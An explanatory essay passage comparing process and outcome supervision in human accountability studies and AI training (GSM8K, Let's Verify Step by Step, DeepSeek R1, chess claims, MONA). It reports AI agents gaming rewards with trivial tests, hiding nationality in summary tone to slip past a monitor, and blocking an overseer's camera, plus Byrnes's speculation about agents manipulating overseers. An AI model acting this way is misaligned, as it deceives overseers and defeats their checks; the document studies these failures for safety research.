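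The advantage depends on whether people can put a good method into words. In 2011 Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga had people learn from examples to predict a number from several features. In the simpler tasks, each feature added or subtracted a certain amount, and people did better when they had to justify their process. In the more complex tasks, the effect of one feature depended on the others, and having to justify the process gave no advantage. The researchers' explanation was that having to justify a process encourages people to work out a rule for each feature, but does not make them better at comparing a new case with similar ones they remember. The complex tasks called for such comparisons, and people who judge in that way have something close to a learned heuristic.

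In 2017 Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, including Tetlock, reported on a much longer study, a ten-month forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people to be held accountable for their accuracy, for their process (how well they followed good forecasting practice), for both, or for neither. The accuracy group forecast better than the process group, and the gap grew over time. But the process group's explanations were more useful to others who read them. People held accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and shared more useful knowledge than the accuracy group.

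Unlike most of the earlier experiments, the tournament gave people months of feedback, so outcome accountability had time to work. The forecasters also could not change the events they were predicting or the scores they received. An agent that guards a network and its alarms may be able to change both the events and its scores, so the tournament is not evidence that rewarding such an agent for results would be safe.

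## Experiments on rewarding reasoning or results

Researchers who train language models can compare process and outcome supervision directly. In one such experiment, a model had to solve a school problem: if Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, how many masks does he use every two days? It calculated that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and answered 12.

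The answer is right, but the second step is nonsense. If trainers label each line of the solution, outcome supervision and process supervision give different labels:

| Line of the solution | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | Correct | Correct |
| "There are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Answer: 12 | Correct | Incorrect |

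Outcome supervision credits every line of a solution when the final answer is right. Under process supervision, someone looks for the first mistake, and that line and every later one lose credit. The difference could matter on the next problem. If the model has learned to multiply by the last number in the question, it will answer 12 instead of 84 when asked for the total of 6 a day over two weeks.

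### Ought's case for supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit research lab, argued for process supervision in *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022). They pointed out that people often trust a plan without seeing the results of similar plans. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the sequence in which it would unfold.

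Their first reason for preferring process supervision is that the results of many important decisions come too late to learn from. Nobody can train a model today on the consequences a policy will have in 30 years. If developers train AI only on results, it will get better at tasks with quick feedback, such as holding people's attention, than at long-range planning. Their second reason is the risk of reward hacking.

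Ought's alternative is to divide a long task into short ones that a person can judge. For instance, to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system could search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the unsuitable ones and summarise the rest. People would train it on each step separately.

A process can look right and still lead to bad results, as it did when doctors prescribed flecainide to suppress extra heartbeats. Most of their colleagues would have approved their reasoning. The telescope's engineers also had evidence from results, because they had tested its parts on the ground. Process supervision can do without the final result of a long task, but people still need some reason to think that the steps they approve are good.

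Ought concedes that developers can almost always improve a system's score on any one measure by adjusting the whole system for that measure. As they do so, the parts stop doing the separate jobs that people understood. This is largely what happened in image recognition and language processing, where networks trained as a whole replaced systems with separately designed parts. Ought hoped that a process-based system could include a component that rejected such changes. A commenter on Ought's post asked why a company under strong pressure to improve results would add that component. The commenter thought cost was a more likely incentive to keep parts separate, since the maker of a robotic arm could reuse a general vision network instead of training a new one.

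### Two experiments with maths problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared supervising a model's reasoning with supervising only its final answers, using a collection of school math problems called GSM8K. To train a model on final answers only, they had it write 96 solutions to each problem and then learn from those that ended in the right answer. They trained other models to imitate complete solutions written by people.

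In the test, each model again wrote 96 solutions. The researchers either took the most common answer or used a *reward model*, a second model that scores solutions, to help choose one. They had trained some reward models on whether the final answer was right and others on people's labels for each step. People also checked the reasoning in a sample of solutions with right answers:

| Training | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
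|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but models trained only on final answers more often reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The figures for reasoning are rough, because they come from 200 problems per model and the people checking the reasoning often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both checkers saw it, and 31.7% if it counted when either one did.

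The outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, but its scores agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. When they rewarded a model for scoring well with this reward model, instead of for right answers alone, the share of right answers with faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Outcome evidence had therefore taught the reward model something about good reasoning. The researchers warn that this may not happen outside maths. A wrong step in maths usually leads to a wrong answer, but manipulating a customer may well lead to a high satisfaction rating.

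Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a model based on GPT-4 and far more human labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The process reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. One doubtful step is therefore enough to give a solution a low score. If the model gives three steps 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40, the solution scores about 0.39.

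When the process reward model chose the best of many solutions to each of 500 test problems, 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. The researchers also tested it on 234 questions from exams published after GPT-4's training data was collected. It chose a right answer to 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

These two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison on a smaller scale. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on the same solutions with different labels. Some learned whether the final answer was right. Others learned whether the large model accepted the solution as a whole, and these did better, because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.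 Those that learned which steps were right did best. The researchers think this is because a label on each step shows where a solution went wrong, which a reward model would otherwise have to infer.

The researchers describe process supervision as having a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), a summary of the work, adds "at least in the math domain". But the researchers judged the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so their result shows that labelling steps helps a reward model choose right answers, not how often the reasoning in those solutions was sound. They also didn't use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions.

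### Why DeepSeek rewarded answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published results for R1-Zero, an experimental model it had trained by rewarding correct final answers and use of the required format, without judging the reasoning in between. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also relied largely on outcome rewards when training its main model, R1, on reasoning tasks.

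DeepSeek tried process reward models and gave three reasons for not using them. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Checking whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labelling is too slow for large-scale training. Finally, a model may learn to exploit mistakes in a learned reward model, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model.

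DeepSeek agreed that process reward models are good at choosing among solutions a model has already written, which is how Lightman and colleagues used theirs. It mostly objected to using one as the source of reward during long training runs, when the learner has many more chances to discover what the reward model overrates. The OpenAI result and DeepSeek's choice are therefore compatible.

### Rewarding claims that a program can check

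Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, avoid a learned reward model for reasoning by rewarding only those steps that a program can check against known facts. They call the method verifiable process supervision and tested it mainly on chess:

1. A language model imitates 10,000 example analyses in a fixed format. Each one discusses three possible moves, for instance whether a move captures a piece, how the game would continue and how likely the player would then be to win.
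2. The model analyses new positions in the same format and chooses a move, and a simple program extracts its claims.
3. The program compares the claims with the rules of chess and with the analysis of a strong chess engine.
4. The model earns reward for a good move and for accurate claims. The training program gives more weight to the kinds of claim that the model still gets wrong.

The researchers compared this with rewarding only the format and the chosen move:

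| Model | Training | Found the best move | Average error in stated chances of winning | Chose the move it had rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Example analyses only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Then outcome rewards | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Then rewards for moves and claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | Example analyses only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
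| R1-Distill-Llama | Then outcome rewards | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | Then rewards for moves and claims | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

After training on outcomes alone, R1-Distill-Llama contradicted its analysis in nearly 70% of positions, yet found the best move about as often as the version with accurate claims. A player could have good reason to follow the outcome-trained model's moves but would be unwise to learn chess from its explanations.

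The improvement in the claims is not surprising, since the researchers rewarded the model for the sort of accuracy they later measured. As a more independent test, they asked three other language models to rate explanations from versions that found the best move equally often. The ratings averaged 3.4 out of 5 for Qwen3-8B trained with verifiable process supervision and 2.6 for the version trained with outcome rewards. The version trained with outcome rewards had not seen the example analyses, however, which may explain some of the difference. Good ratings also don't show that the written analysis led the model to its move.

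Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on GSM8K with a much smaller model. It answered about 76% of problems correctly whether they rewarded only the answer or the steps as well. The arithmetic in its steps was right 90.5% of the time when they also rewarded the steps, and 65.8% when they rewarded only the answer. Rewarding only the answer didn't make the arithmetic worse, since it had been right 63.8% of the time before, though the paper's abstract suggests otherwise. It did clearly make the model less consistent, as the share of final answers that matched the conclusion of the model's own reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%.

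### Solutions that people can check

A solution can be correct at every step and still be hard for a person to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to fix this for a model's solutions to school maths problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a larger model for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in one role and wrong solutions in another. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

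As the training to make solutions checkable went on, people with little time became better at judging the honest solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones. Training a model only to get the right answer nearly doubled the errors people made in judging its solutions. The model trained to be checkable was less accurate than this one, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

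Later results suggest that how much performance drops depends on what makes a solution checkable. R1-Zero often mixed languages in its reasoning. When DeepSeek added a reward for using one language in R1, performance fell slightly. Kim and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when they made claims checkable by a program. Kirchner and colleagues tested how easily a person can find a mistake, which neither of these results measures. Rewarding reasoning for looking acceptable can also make it less informative, since a model may learn to leave out what an overseer would object to.

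### How MONA trains an agent

A model that acts over several steps can also exploit its reward by using an early step to make a later one easier to pass. Suppose a coding agent first writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns reward when the program passes those tests. It may learn to write tests that almost any program would pass.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the incentive for such plans. MONA, which relies on foresight approval, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It works as follows:

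1. The agent takes one step, such as writing the tests.
2. The overseer estimates how useful this step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next.
3. The training program adds this approval to any reward that the step earned immediately.
4. It adjusts the agent to make steps with a high total more likely. Rewards from later steps play no part in this adjustment.
5. The agent takes its next step, and the process repeats.

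If the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

I(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where I is the immediate reward, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards from later steps, and E means the expected value. The number γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of distant rewards. MONA instead favours the action with the highest value of

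I(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through the overseer's prediction that each step will be useful.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the overseer mildly prefers thorough tests, but easy tests let the agent earn more for its program. Both methods use the same rewards, approval included, and we ignore the discount γ:

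| | Reward and approval for the tests | Later reward for the program | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Easy tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests, while MONA favours thorough ones. Even if the overseer did not notice that the easy tests were too easy, and both kinds scored 0.9 in the first column, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer easy tests, whereas ordinary training would still favour them.

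### What MONA prevented and what it cost

Farquhar and colleagues tested three tasks that allow this kind of cheating. In the coding task, another language model checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. For instance, when it had to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. It earned high reward but did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

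In the second task, an agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. The agent trained with MONA scored close to 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

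A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but that may not be why the ordinary agent hid it. The researchers once rewarded such mentions by accident, and the agent still used tone. They think this is because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third task was a simple game in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with a box and then pushed in both boxes for extra reward. The agent trained with MONA and accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended.

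In the game, the researchers also added random errors to the approval, and the more they added, the less reliably the agent completed the task. An agent that also learned from rewards a few steps ahead could make up for some of this loss, but if it looked too far ahead, it began to block the camera. Without any approval, the agent had to look several steps ahead to complete the task at all. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA would find the best possible policy with ideal approval, so in theory any loss in performance comes from what the overseer fails to foresee.

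Using results to make approval more accurate can bring the cheating back. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval of a summary on the decision a separate, fixed model made after reading it. The agent learned to influence that model through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Christiano saw this danger in an overseer who accepts "it worked" as a reason.

MONA cannot prevent cheating within a single step, so the coding agent could still write a program that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers. The researchers therefore recommend steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. In early 2025 they advised developers not to use MONA yet, because they thought people could still detect and correct most cheating. They intended the method for later systems whose plans people could no longer understand.

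### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, criticised a version of this idea that he later identified with MONA, but accepted that it solves a narrow problem. If training never depends on an action's effects in the world, it cannot reinforce an agent for gaining money or influence that raises its later rewards.

But he thinks a capable agent could acquire long-term aims anyway. Predicting the future helps an agent predict what an overseer will approve, since the overseer's expectations are partly correct. The agent might therefore come to want certain future results, and pursuing them would usually earn approval too. In an unfamiliar situation, it might pursue those results against the overseer's wishes, and by then it could be too late to correct it. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that MONA removes an incentive for long-term cheating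 but does not guarantee that it won't happen.

Byrnes also expects the method to make advanced agents much less capable. Suppose an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a supplier at what temperature it tempers the steel in its bolts. That might be the right question, but an overseer who hasn't followed the design closely could not tell. Since the agent cares only about approval, the overseer must be able to rate this question above perhaps a million similar ones that would not help, and not just find it reasonable. Byrnes thinks this could require the overseer to repeat much of the project.

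An overseer could reduce the problem by asking the agent to explain its proposal, which MONA allows. Byrnes predicts that such explanations would gradually become manipulative where the overseer cannot check them. The overseer could also spend weeks investigating a proposal during training, or ask a team of specialists, though this may take too much work to do often. Byrnes bases his argument on how he expects future AI to work, and says he may have missed good replies to it.

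The coding experiment partly answers this objection, because MONA produced better programs even though the overseer ignored how much the tests covered. But that task had only two steps, and an overseer could judge the first without knowing the history of a long project, so the result is little evidence about the aeroplane.

### Markers who knew the answers

Most of these experiments use tasks where someone can check the answer, so that researchers can tell which method worked. School maths has answer keys, a chess engine is stronger than the models it evaluates, and Farquhar and colleagues chose the rule that determined whether a loan decision was correct.

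The people who judged the reasoning often knew the correct answers too. Uesato and colleagues gave their judges a complete correct solution to each problem, and Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the final answer. A judge who knows that the answer is 12 can tell that a solution ending in 18 contains a mistake and keep looking until she finds it. Ought recommended process supervision for decisions whose results may not appear for decades, when judges would have no correct answer to check against. Researchers could test something closer to that situation by hiding the answers from the people who judge the steps, and using the answers only afterwards to see whether those judgements had produced a better model.
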